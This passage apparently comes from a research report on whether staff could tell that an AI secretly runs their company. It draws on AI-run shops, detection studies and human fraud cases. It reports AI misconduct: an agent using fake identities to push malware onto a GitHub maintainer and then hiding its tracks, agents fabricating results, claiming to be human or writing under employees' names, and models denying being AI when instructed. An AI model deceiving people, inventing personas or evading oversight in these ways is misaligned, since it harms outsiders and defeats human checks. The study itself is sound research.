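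Willison objects to the experiment because of people like these officials. The baristas agreed to work for an AI, but the police never agreed to deal with one. Neither did the suppliers, who received emails headed "EMERGENCY" when Mona needed to undo an order. Willison thinks a human should approve any action that affects outsiders. Requiring approval would also have stopped the emails to the licensing department, but an AI-controlled company would have no human in a position to give it.

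### A worker who guessed

Bengt came closer than Luna or Mona to employing someone who didn't know their boss was an AI. Andon Labs wanted a small gym on the roof of its office and asked Bengt to get it assembled. The agent had a phone, internet access and a camera that overlooked the roof. It wrote to people on Taskrabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, without saying that it was an AI, and got eight rejections, according to ProgKids. A worker eventually agreed to come. Bengt phoned him with instructions and watched him through the camera, but never told him that it was an AI or that it was watching. It paid him about ten times the minimum wage and left him a very good review.

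Andon Labs called the worker afterwards and found that he already knew about the AI, because Bengt had sounded like a bot when it rang to confirm the details. He thought this was funny and had no complaints. Booking had been easy, the money had come quickly, and gig work was already fairly automated.

The case has opposite implications for whether unwitting staff would notice that an AI runs their company and whether they would report it. The worker became suspicious almost at once, from a phone call, but still turned up, built the gym and took the money. The illustrative calculation of how a workforce might expose its employer gave noticing a modest chance of success. This worker noticed easily, but he took none of the later steps because he saw nothing to report.

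This is limited evidence. The worker described his suspicion only after the job, when the company behind it called him, and people who learn a surprising fact often feel that they knew it all along. He had also guessed only that the caller was a machine, and may naturally have assumed, correctly, that a person owned it and wanted a gym. He was good-humoured about a single, generously paid job, but it is less clear how he would have felt if Bengt had told him about the camera while he was working.

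His main clue was the phone call, and many gig jobs don't involve a call. A worker on RentAHuman who dealt with a poster only in writing would have had no voice to judge by, and the "human" label, which nearly every poster carried, was not dependable.

### Colleagues who made things up

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up, HurumoAI, and staffed it with AI agents that had names, job titles and voices. Ash Roy, the agent with the title of chief technology officer, phoned to say that user testing had finished and that performance on mobile phones had improved by 40%. None of this had happened, and HurumoAI had no development team to do the work.

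Ratliff could tell the report was false because he had founded the company. Somebody hired last month to write its adverts would probably have believed it and might have put the 40% in an advert. The agent was making up a plausible answer, as language models often do, and only a person who knew the real state of the product could catch it. Dividing work between people who never meet can protect a secret in the same way, though this agent was not protecting one.

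Before Andon Market, Andon Labs worked with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. According to The Next Web, Claudius, the AI agent in charge, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Staff who know they are dealing with an AI would see that this was false, but unwitting staff would believe it until somebody went to meet Claudius in person.

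### The signs and how long they might last

The table lists the clues these businesses produced, each beside the innocent explanation an unwitting employee might reach first. The last column is a judgement, not a measurement.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Innocent explanation | Would better models remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial voice | Bengt's phone call | An automated booking service | Probably |
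| No face and no visits | Luna's interviews, Mona's sketch | A manager who works remotely | The missing face perhaps, the missing visits no |
| Forgotten rules and rotas | Luna's handbook | A disorganised manager | Probably |
| Odd orders | Eggs, gloves, tinned tomatoes | A careless manager who never visits | Many of them |
| Invented facts | HurumoAI, Claudius | A manager who exaggerates or lies | Some of them |
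| Unfailing leniency | All 26 leave requests | A kind or timid manager | Probably |

Every sign has an innocent explanation that an ordinary employee would find more likely than an AI with no owner, but some signs are more telling than others. Plenty of human managers lose a rota, as Luna did the day after the shop opened, when it emailed every employee asking someone to come in. Fewer would write a disciplinary policy and then apparently not know it existed, as Luna did. Luna also could not reproduce its own logo, a moon face that came out slightly different on the merchandise and the mural. A human with the original file would have sent it to the printer.

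Forgetfulness is probably the easiest sign to fix, since it depends on how an agent stores and looks up its notes. Leniency may also disappear. In the replays, the more capable models chose dismissal more consistently, and The Star quotes Petersson's warning that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals". A harsher AI manager would not necessarily be harder to detect, because employees who have just lost a day's leave or a job look for somebody to appeal to.

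Some of the odd orders came more from a lack of information than from poor reasoning. A smarter model that had never seen the café's kitchen could still order the wrong things unless it asked the staff first. Asking would reduce mistakes, but it would also remind the staff that their manager was never there.

The lunchroom shop gives some evidence of which faults last. In the first phase, staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In the second, Claudius got a newer model, a customer database and better tools for stock and payments. Revenue rose and the weeks of losses mostly stopped, but Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and imposters. Employees who discover that their boss will agree to almost anything may wonder whether the boss is human, but they may choose not to ask because they benefit from the arrangement.

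Better models would also do little to help when the software stops. John Torous and Jill Noorily, from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy something at Andon Market in June while Luna was offline. The employee on duty did not have permission to take cash, a card or an app payment. The visitors exchanged emails with the shop for about two weeks, receiving contradictory instructions and payment links that failed, and the mugs they bought arrived broken.

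An outage like this can leave an employee with a customer at the counter and no manager to ask. At Andon Market, the employee can call people at Andon Labs. At a company secretly run by an AI, the employee might find that nobody answered at any number, which would be a better clue to the AI's control than an oversized order of napkins. A stand-in human manager could deal with the customer, but would then be the one trying to reach head office.

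### Why the staff had little to fear

The people who worked for these agents had unusual protection. Andon Labs legally employs the café's baristas and the shop's staff, who also get fair wages, according to Fortune. The lab's reason, quoted in The Next Web, is that nobody's livelihood should depend on an AI's judgement alone. Petersson said the lab would also step in if an agent made an illegal or unethical decision. An employee who finds it restful to have an AI as a boss might find it less so if only the AI could pay the wages.

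The employees were also few, and they worked in public. Reporters have visited the shop, quoted its staff and followed the dismissal for months. In KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from around the start of December 2026, a producer talks to the employees about the fallout. People who stay in a job like this may be more relaxed about AI than most, and unlike a packer at an obscure warehouse, they know that a journalist would listen if something went wrong.

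The staff who dealt with an AI manager for months knew what it was. The job applicants, the licensing officials and the man who built the gym may not have known, but they dealt with an agent only for a phone call, a few emails or a single job. These cases therefore don't show what someone would have learned by working for Luna for a year without being told it was an AI.

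## Experiments on whether people can tell an AI from a human

A manager who never visits can reach staff through emails, phone calls, video meetings and hiring decisions. Researchers have tested whether people can tell an AI from a human in most of these. People do badly with short typed chats and recorded voices, and much better when they speak with an AI live.

### Typed conversations

In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Questioners chatted with a human and an AI on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. Random guessing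 would have been right half the time.

GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, beat the real human in 73% of its games when prompted to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Meta's Llama 3.1 won 56% with the same character. With little more than an instruction to seem human, GPT-4.5 won only 36% and Llama 3.1 won 38%. The invented personality therefore helped both models a great deal, and an AI that managed staff through a persona would also have an invented personality.

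The questioners weren't simply guessing, since they usually recognised ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, although they still chose it over the human in 23% of its games. But many used methods that didn't work well. They made small talk in 61% of games, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. They did best when they said something bizarre or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". Employees often make small talk with their managers, but few would test them in these ways. People who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at the test.

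The typical game lasted about four minutes and contained eight messages, so GPT-4.5 had to pass as a shy young person only briefly. A manager has to write longer messages and remember them. However, these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then.

In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and AIs talked in shared chat rooms, and the people picked out the AIs with high confidence. The AIs' messages were on average more than three times as long as the people's. Length is a useful clue in a chat room, but a human manager may also write long messages. AI models were worse than the people at picking out other AIs, so an employee who asked a chatbot whether an AI had written the manager's emails might not learn much.

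An AI could also invent a group of colleagues who talk to each other in the staff chat. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to tell real online discussions from AI-written ones. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge, and people did little better than chance on those with 16 posts, perhaps because they lost focus.

### Faces and voices

A persona usually needs a profile picture, which is unlikely to reveal that the persona is an AI. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine studies of realistic AI-made photographs of faces. In many of the studies, untrained people did about as well as they would have by guessing.

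Recorded voices are no easier to identify as human or AI. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested participants on 16 clips from simulated scam calls, some with human voices and some with synthetic ones. On average, participants did worse than chance. They listened for hesitations, pauses and emotion, which speech software can now imitate, and they often mistook human recordings for AI. An employee who relied on these cues might suspect a human manager who spoke in a flat voice, or trust a synthetic one that hesitated.

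Speech systems do much worse when they have to hold a conversation. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that take in speech and reply in speech, and none passed. Judges thought human speakers were human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, but they thought no system was human more than 38% of the time in either language. Similarly, the man who built Bengt's rooftop gym guessed from one phone call that he was dealing with a bot.

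Recorded and live video differ in a similar way. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people judged whether recorded videos were real or deepfakes, AI-made videos that imitate a person. They correctly identified 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes. They were equally confident about both kinds, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether a video had fooled them.

*You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) recorded people's brain activity and eye movements while they watched silent videos, to test whether the brain detects deepfakes that viewers don't consciously notice. The recordings showed no clear difference between real videos and deepfakes, but they did change when people watched a lookalike. This gives little support to the idea that employees could learn to trust a gut feeling about a face on a screen.

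Live video agents were far less convincing. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), 80.5% of people who talked to one said they had realised within ten seconds that it was an AI, and only 1% said they never had. The main clues were unnatural movement, tone of voice and facial expression, and some people said the agent looked too perfect. These answers probably overstate how quickly people spotted the AI. The researchers gave away the answer by asking how long it took to realise that the agent was an AI, and people may not like to admit being fooled. But even if a third of them were exaggerating, an AI manager would be taking a big risk by appearing on video.

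The easy solution is to leave the camera off, as Luna did in its interviews. Staff may find this unfriendly, but remote workers are used to it. Fraudsters used a fake video meeting to steal money from the engineering firm Arup, so a short, prepared appearance may be enough when nobody expects a trick.

### Hiring decisions

An AI's decisions might also give it away. *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions* (Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, 2025), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, compared hiring choices by humans and AI. The researchers paid 277 freelance recruiters in Ecuador to choose between two applicants for each of ten vacancies. The applicants had similar experience and education, but in most pairs they differed in gender, sexual orientation or migrant status.

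Four teams of 277 AI agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, faced the same kind of choice. The "Robots" received only the task. Each "Avatar" impersonated one of the human recruiters, using details such as age and work experience. Each "Clone" did the same but saw only the information its human counterpart had looked at. The "Randomistas" imitated a coin toss.

Abril and colleagues then gave every recruiter a score, θ, for how machine-like their choices were. The score came from a model that psychologists use to mark exams, with a typical AI's choices as the answer key. In its standard form, the chance that a recruiter makes the same choice as the typical AI is

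P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

Here b is the score at which a recruiter has a 50% chance of matching the AI, and a measures how sharply that choice separates high scorers from low ones.

On a scale where the average human scores 0 and the unit is the spread among humans, the average Robot scored 1.77, the average Avatar 1.53 and the average Clone 0.80. The Randomistas scored −0.30, closer to the humans than any of the others. A mixture of 89% Randomista and 11% Robot best matched the human scores. Human recruiters were inconsistent when two applicants were closely matched, while the AI tended to favour the same things each time.

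Consistency might therefore be a clue to an AI manager, as with Luna and Mona's unfailing leniency about leave.

It would take many decisions to be sure, though. Suppose a is 0.4 and b is −1, roughly the size of the values that Abril and colleagues estimated. The average human then matches the typical AI 60% of the time, and the average Robot matches it 75% of the time. After ten decisions by a Robot, the evidence would typically favour AI by a ratio of less than 2. It would take about 100 decisions to reach the ratio of 150 in the earlier example of an employee with an odd manager.

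Nobody in the experiment had to spot the AI. The differences appeared only when researchers compared thousands of choices. An auditor could perhaps make that comparison, but a warehouse worker couldn't, because an employee might see only a handful of hiring decisions a year and wouldn't know what an AI would have chosen.

The human recruiters were themselves somewhat unwitting. Abril and colleagues told them they were being hired as consultants to check that a hiring platform was reliable, when the study was really about the recruiters' choices. Most had studied human resources, and the platform looked like normal software for the field, so they had little reason to suspect another purpose.

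### From a five-minute test to a job

Everyone who took Jones and Bergen's test knew that one of the two witnesses was an AI. The deepfake experiment shows how much such a warning matters. Participants called 72% of the deepfakes fake, but also 21% of the real videos, so they were about 3.4 times as likely to say "fake" when the video was a deepfake. Half of the videos were deepfakes, so a participant who said "fake" was right 77% of the time. An employee with the same skill might think that only one manager in 10,000 is a deepfake. If a manager then looks fake on a call, the employee should raise the estimate for that manager to only about one in 2,900, and could reasonably blame the internet connection.

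Even this assumes that the employee is paying attention to whether the manager is real. According to truth-default theory, most people wouldn't be.

An employee does have much more time. If every video call gave fresh evidence as good as one video in the experiment, about 15 calls with a deepfake would typically be enough to raise the employee's estimate of the chance that the caller is fake from one in 10,000 to even odds. In practice it would take longer, because the same employee would be looking at the same face, made by the same software, and someone who overlooks its stiff mouth on one call will probably overlook it on the next. *Human or Machine?* also found that the length of a spoken conversation made little difference to whether an AI could pass as human.

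Employees have more to go on than conversation. They can also notice broken promises and compare their doubts with colleagues. Doubts that several employees form separately are stronger evidence than one employee's doubts on 15 calls.

None of these experiments had people work for months under an AI that they believed was a human manager. Such an experiment would be the most useful one for this question, but researchers would have to deceive people about their livelihood, and an ethics committee might well refuse. The short tests can show how convincing a persona is in its first few minutes, but not how long it would stay convincing.

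### Asking the manager

A suspicious employee could ask whether they're dealing with an AI, but many people avoid such a direct question. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. For its *RealityTest*, 784 people from 49 countries wrote or spoke what they would say if they weren't sure whether they were dealing with an AI. Only 31% asked directly. Others tried questions like "Are you married?", suggested a video call or asked for a cupcake recipe. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real person. Employees might hesitate for a similar reason, since they could lose their job if they offend a boss.

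In tests, whether a model admitted to being an AI depended a lot on which model it was, and even more on how the question was phrased. When asked directly, the 17 text models that AISI tested admitted it between 8% and 92% of the time, and six speech models between 10% and 57%. Across all kinds of question, GPT-4o admitted it in 13% of conversations and the newer GPT-5.1 in 86%. Another 20 turns of conversation made some models more honest and others less so.

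In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne notes that AI developers' model specifications and usage policies agree with EU and US law on the principle that people should know when they are talking to an AI. But all eight leading models Wynne tested hid that they were AIs when the operator told them to. Seven also claimed to be human without being told to when this helped them with their task. Luna was more honest, because it admitted it was an AI when asked, though it didn't volunteer this.

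Seeming human could help an AI manager hire people or deal with a slow supplier, so it might claim to be human for the same ordinary business reasons that led Mona to write under employees' names.

### The fake accounts on GitHub

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI models could break into a simulated computer network, and had given them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, instead tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. A maintainer, the volunteer or employee who looks after such a project, has to approve any changes. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code.

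The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that it also told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair".

A company would give an agent better opportunities to do this. If staff grew suspicious of one regional manager, the agent could announce that the manager had left and introduce another. The new manager would have a good excuse for not remembering what the old one had promised. Personas might also outlast the agent that made them. One agent in AISI's test left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used the accounts.

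The maintainer's defence was to check the code, which didn't require knowing whether the people recommending it were real. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a secure environment. Staff could similarly protect themselves by checking what a manager asks them to do. This works for a suspicious payment or contract, but helps less when the work itself is harmless.

The test conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In 112 of the 122 runs, the agents took no unauthorised action of this kind, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The agent kept up its deception for days at most, and failed. The test is therefore good evidence that an agent may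 invent people without being told to, but it does little to show that one could employ somebody under a false identity for a year.

### Why rules might not hold

One possible excuse for Mythos 5 is that it thought the maintainer was part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, examined this by replaying the incident in a simulation. They edited the summary the model used to track its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. When the researchers then asked Mythos 5 separately about the attack, it usually said, correctly, that the attack would harm a real person. But it still attacked when it went back to the task. Even after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

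This gap is a problem for anyone who relies on a developer's rules. A model may answer a question about honesty correctly and still deceive people when deception helps it finish a long task, such as running a company.

Mythos 5 also made the human participants' mistake in reverse, often arguing that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool. Human programmers use those tools too, so the file didn't prove this. An employee could make the same error by treating a manager's polished emails as proof that the manager is an AI, when many human managers now have AI write their emails.

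Six of the eight models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested in 100 simulated scenarios sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of its attempts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, although Astra usually thought the results it was getting were fake. Three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or less. They also suspected more often that the researchers were testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, so it is unclear whether they had become more trustworthy or just better at recognising a test.

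Even an aligned model can break the rules if somebody alters it or gives it new instructions. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A person or an agent with a copy can retrain it to claim that it is human, and the developer can't switch it off. Often retraining isn't necessary. When AISI added the sentence "Never say you are AI" to the models' instructions, the share of conversations in which they disclosed that they were AI fell to between 3% and 27%. For Claude Opus, it fell from nearly 90% to under 5%. An agent that ran a company could add that sentence to the instructions of whatever program answered the staff.

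If 30 employees each asked once, and each had an independent 3% chance of an honest answer, there would still be a 60% chance that at least one of them got it. But like any AI disclosure, the answer would not reveal who controlled the company.

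## Remote firms and remote workers with invented identities

People have worked for months alongside colleagues who didn't exist, or for employers who had lied about who they were. Humans ran the deception in every known case, so these cases can't show whether an AI could sustain one. They are better evidence of how much remote staff can find out about a company and how often they try.

### A design agency with invented managers

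Madbird was a British design agency that hired more than 50 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the BBC's *Jobfished*, they worked from home and communicated by email and Zoom. The founder, Ali Ayad, was a real person who interviewed applicants himself, often for more than an hour. But at least six of the most senior employees were personas with other people's photographs. One was the supposed co-founder, Dave Stanfield, who had a LinkedIn profile and sent emails to staff. His photograph was of a man who made beehives in Prague. When an employee wanted to contact Stanfield, Ayad said to write to him because he was too busy with work for Nike to take a call.

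About 40 people seemed to attend an all-staff Zoom meeting in January 2021. Somebody had logged in as Nigel White, a supposed graphic designer whose picture came from a stock-photo library. White's absence would have been noticeable in an office, but in a video meeting a silent participant with an invented identity looks like anyone else with the camera off.

The staff had an obvious reason to be suspicious because nobody had paid them. Their contracts promised only commission for the first six months, then a salary of about £35,000 for most of them. One salesman pitched to 10,000 possible clients in five months, but Madbird never completed a deal. New employees assumed that their contracts were unusual and that their managers had salaries. A frank conversation about pay might have corrected this, but such conversations are easier in person than on Zoom. Ayad also told one person that he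 was a Mormon from Utah and others that he came from Lebanon. In truth-default theory, contradictions are one trigger for suspicion, but an employee who had heard only one version could not notice the contradiction.

Gemma Brett, a designer, became suspicious after two weeks. She wanted to know what her commute would be like after the pandemic, so she looked up the office address and found a block of flats in Kensington. An estate agent confirmed that the building was purely residential. Brett told Antonia Stuart, a colleague she trusted, and they ran reverse image searches. They found that Madbird had taken almost all of its portfolio from other websites, and that some of the people they had been messaging didn't exist.

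Brett and Stuart considered leaving quietly, because they were scared and had no idea who was behind the con. But they worried that colleagues might get into trouble by closing deals based on lies, so they emailed all the staff under the name Jane Smith. This worked better than Frederic Whitehurst's letters to superiors at the FBI, because Ayad couldn't ignore a complaint that everyone had read. He replied the next morning that he was as shocked as they were. Soon afterwards he stopped answering calls, and the website went offline.

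The case provides a rough check on the earlier illustrative figure, which gave each unwitting employee a 1.5% chance per year of exposing the company. Madbird lasted about five months after its first recruits started. If 50 staff had all been there throughout, they would have worked about 21 years in total. One exposure in that time is a rate of nearly 5% per employee per year, about three times the earlier figure. However, this is a single case, known only because somebody exposed it, and paid staff would have had less reason to ask questions.

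Brett had been at Madbird for two weeks, while some of her colleagues had been there for almost six months. New employees may be more likely to look up basic facts like an address. The others also had more to lose if the company was fake. Chris Doocey, a sales manager, had run up £10,000 of credit card debt while waiting for a first pay cheque.

Three former employees later won a tribunal order for £19,000 in wages. But the order was against the company, which Ayad had described as insolvent, and not against Ayad himself. Employees of an AI-controlled company could win a similar order and have no human to pursue.

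After a year of investigation, the BBC still couldn't be sure that Ayad was in charge of Madbird. Its reporters seriously considered whether an anonymous mastermind was behind the company, but Ayad named nobody and they had no other leads. Ayad probably did control it, but if professional reporters couldn't settle the question in a year, an employee who discovers that the head office is a block of flats is unlikely to work out which person or AI is sending the emails.

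### Editors who paid on time

Peace Data presented itself as a non-profit news site and hired freelance journalists to write about war, corruption and human rights. *How Journalists Become an Unwitting Cog in the Influence Machine* (Wanless and Walters, 2020) reports that on 1 September 2020 more than twenty of them, including Laura Walters, learned that they had been writing for a Russian influence operation.

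The editors were invented personas with AI-generated photographs. *IRA Again*, by Nimmo, François and colleagues, reports that they had accounts on Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn, though some had few connections there. Jake Sullivan, the editor-in-chief, had two Facebook friends, one of whom was another invented editor. The site started publishing original articles in English in mid-March, so its English-language writers had less than six months to discover that the editors were fake.

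Reuters' *Duped by Russia, freelancers ensnared in disinformation campaign* draws on interviews with six of the writers. They were paid promptly, at $100 to $250 per article. When Walters submitted an article about Chinese political influence in New Zealand, a persona called Alice Schultz replied, deploring how countries "like China (or Russia)" meddle in democracies. Some writers noticed no political direction. One was uncomfortable because the editors kept asking for a particular spin, but real publications also have political leanings, and a freelancer who dislikes an editor's changes will usually accept them or stop writing for that editor.

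All six said they had not known about the Russian backing. The FBI tipped off Facebook, which investigated and removed the accounts. After the announcement, Reuters contacted a supposed associate editor, who denied everything by email and declined to speak by phone or video. A writer who had asked for a call before taking the job might also have been refused, but would have had less reason to find the refusal strange.

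Real writers helped disguise an outlet like this because they made fewer language errors than the Russian operators and gave the site authentic names. But Nimmo and colleagues point out that hiring them also created "a pool of witnesses". The Daily Beast's *Leaked Documents Show Russian Trolls Tried to Infiltrate Left-Wing Media* later used private chat logs and emails to show that the personas had asked writers to place articles in established left-wing magazines. Unwitting staff may therefore be more useful to investigators after a company is exposed than as an early warning.

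One writer's reaction suggests that he took the work more because he didn't know who was behind it than because he needed the money. Jack Delaney had lost a restaurant job in the pandemic and wrote three articles for $100 each, according to CNN's *How an American who lost his job due to Covid-19 got roped* (2020). He had hoped that a regular column would be his big break. When he learned who he had been working for, he said he wanted no association with an authoritarian regime, and was angrier with himself than with Vladimir Putin. He would probably have turned the work down if he had known. It is less clear that he would have objected as strongly to working for an AI, since his stated objection was to an authoritarian regime.

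### What FIN7's recruits noticed

The crime group FIN7 had a harder secret to keep because its recruits had to do criminal work. It stole payment card details from restaurants and shops, and hired some of its technical staff through a front company called Combi Security. Combi claimed to do penetration testing, in which a client pays a security firm to attack its computers and report the weaknesses. An honest tester and a criminal may do much the same work, and the main difference is whether the owner of the computers has agreed to it.

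Fedir Hladyr joined Combi as a systems administrator in August 2015, thinking it was a legitimate firm. According to his plea agreement, as described in Naked Security's *Fin7 sysadmin pleads guilty to running IT for billion-dollar crime syndicate*, he never came across contracts with clients, reports telling clients what was wrong with their security, or measures to protect the confidential information that Combi took from them. Hladyr admitted that he "quickly realized" what Combi was, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *High-level organizer of notorious hacking group FIN7 sentenced to ten years*. He stayed until his arrest in 2018, rose to manage other hackers and made at least $100,000.

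Andrii Kolpakov, another manager, also said he had answered an advertisement for an honest job. The Record's *FIN7 manager sentenced to 7 years for role in global hacking scheme* reports that his lawyer told the court he had joined unwittingly and was then "backed into a corner". Prosecutors replied that the crime would have been obvious to such a key employee, and that Combi existed partly to give workers plausible deniability. The U.S. Department of Justice added that Kolpakov earned far more than he could have in comparable lawful work in Ukraine, and that he kept working after hearing that other members had been arrested.

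Both men had good reason to exaggerate how innocent they were at first, so their accounts are weak evidence of how long the front fooled anyone. CyberScoop's *Andrii Kolpakov, who supervised hackers for FIN7, sentenced to 7 years* notes it is unclear whether all of the roughly 70 people involved knew they were breaking the law. Junior staff who saw only part of the work might have taken longer to realise this than Hladyr, who ran the servers.

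One recruit's experience at Bastion Secure, FIN7's next sham firm, is better documented. Recorded Future's *FIN7 Recruits Talent for Push into Ransomware* follows a source of the threat-intelligence firm Gemini Advisory through three stages of hiring. The interview, conducted by text message, gave no sign of a crime, and the practice assignments looked normal for the job. Then Bastion Secure gave the recruit access to a "client" company's network, with no legal documents and no explanation of where the access had come from. The recruit became highly suspicious, and earlier oddities, such as a heavy fine for installing antivirus software, started to make sense. Gemini's analysts examined the software the recruit had received, connected it to FIN7 and gave the evidence to the police.

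A person with ties to an intelligence firm is probably more alert than most applicants, but the timing is still informative because the work itself prompted the suspicion. The recruit knew what a real security job looks like, and this one lacked something every real one has. Skilled staff at an AI-controlled company with a criminal purpose might notice the crime just as quickly. They might not learn who was behind it, since even Gemini needed technical analysis to identify FIN7.

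These two firms also weaken the earlier argument that publicising one AI-controlled company would help to expose others. Combi Security ended after US prosecutors publicly named it in 2018, but by 2021 FIN7 was recruiting through Bastion Secure, advertising jobs at $800 to $1,200 a month on ordinary job sites. Publicity helps only those applicants who have heard of the scam and recognise it under a new name.

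### North Korean workers and their helpers

In another kind of fraud, the worker uses a false identity to deceive the employer. North Korea sends IT workers abroad, mostly to China and Russia, where they use stolen or purchased identities to get remote jobs at Western companies. North Korea takes much of their pay. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker* (2026), with figures from October 2026, describes schemes that affected more than 70 US companies. Prosecutors charged 14 people, and agents searched more than 40 suspected "laptop farms" in Texas and seized about 187 devices. A laptop farm is usually somebody's home, where a helper keeps company laptops switched on so that workers abroad can log in and appear to be in the United States.

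*Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that the workers in the indictment earned more than $3 million from about 70 companies, or roughly $43,000 per company. Many American programmers earn more than twice that in a year, so the average job may have lasted only a few months. A few workers could still have lasted for years, and prosecutors say that two helpers hosted laptops from 2019 to 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes an earlier scheme that used at least 80 stolen identities, reached more than 100 companies and made over $5 million.

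Some employers discovered the fraud through what the worker did after being hired. KnowBe4, a company that trains people to recognise security threats, described its own case in July 2024. It had interviewed a software engineer four times by video, checked references and run a background check, which came back clean because the identity belonged to a real American. His photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. Soon after the company laptop arrived, KnowBe4's security software detected malware on it. Staff asked the engineer to join a call, but he said he was unavailable and then stopped replying.

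KnowBe4 was somewhat lucky that its North Korean engineer did something alarming right away. An engineer who just wrote good code would have been harder to catch, and an AI manager that just ran a warehouse well might be too.

The helpers resemble the staff of an AI-controlled company more than the deceived employers do, because a controller who can't be physically present pays them to do tasks that require a person or an address. Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm at home, where she looked after the workers' laptops, installed remote-access software and filled out identity forms. Fortune (2025) reports that she charged $176,850. HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme* describes two men who each received 18 months in prison for hosting laptops that employers thought were at the workers' own homes.

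People who did this almost certainly knew that an employer was wrong about where its worker was, but they may not have known that the worker was North Korean. According to an FBI notice that Greig describes, recruiters typically say they are Chinese or East Asian and need a temporary US presence, or are Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. The FBI also reports that recruiters look for Americans under financial stress and make the requests sound mundane. A helper who accepts such a story can use it to answer awkward questions and has a reason not to ask more.

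The FBI notice describes North Koreans who get jobs at Western companies and then pay freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or nearby countries, a fraction of the salary to do all the work. The company doesn't know who is doing its work, and the freelancer may not know which company the work is for. An AI could act as the middleman in the same way, without having to meet either side.

### A meeting full of familiar faces

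A fraud at the engineering firm Arup shows that a video call can overcome an employee's suspicion. In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong received a message, seemingly from the chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, according to Hong Kong police, but then joined a video meeting with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers worth about $25 million and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office about a week later.

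The employee rightly suspected the first message, but then dropped that suspicion on weaker evidence. Several familiar faces seem like independent witnesses, but here one group of fraudsters controlled them all. Personas at an AI-controlled company could reassure a doubtful employee in the same way, by vouching for each other. Checking with head office, which finally exposed the fraud at Arup, would be of little use there because the AI would be running head office.

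### Which checks exposed people

The table compares who was fooled and who found out.

| Case | Who was deceived | How long it lasted | Who found out, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madbird | More than 50 staff | About five months | Two employees, from the address and photographs |
| Peace Data | More than 20 writers | Less than six months for English-language writers | The FBI and Facebook |
| Combi Security | An unknown share of about 70 people | Not long for Hladyr, by his account | Hladyr, from missing client paperwork |
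| Bastion Secure | One documented recruit | Until the first real assignment | The recruit, from the task, and then analysts |
| North Korean workers | More than 70 companies in the October 2026 case | Months on average, perhaps years for some | Employers' security staff and federal investigators |
| Arup | One employee | About a week | The employee, by asking head office |

People in these cases usually found out by checking a claim against something the deceiver didn't control, such as a map, a photograph's original source or the contracts a real business would have. Hardly anyone found out by studying a face or a voice. Research on everyday lies similarly found that outside information exposed far more lies than behaviour did.

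Many of the checks were easy, but few people made them. Combi Security's website listed several of its victims as clients, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Members of Notorious International Cybercrime Group “Fin7” in Custody*, so a phone call to one of them could have exposed the firm. The BBC contacted all 42 brands that Madbird listed as former clients, and none of those that replied had worked with Madbird. Nike also confirmed that it had never employed Ayad, whose claimed years there were central to his story. His staff could have asked Nike too, but people rarely check a new boss's work history with a former employer.

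Reverse image search is becoming less useful. It exposed Madbird's managers because their photographs belonged to other people, but a newly generated face has no original to find. In 2020, Nimmo and colleagues could still identify Peace Data's portraits by faults such as mismatched spectacle frames. The face studies in the previous section found that people now often do little better than chance at spotting such pictures. An address is harder to fake because somebody can go and look. Bastion Secure claimed to have an office in a Moscow tower, but when Gemini contacted the tower's managers, they confirmed that the company had no space there.

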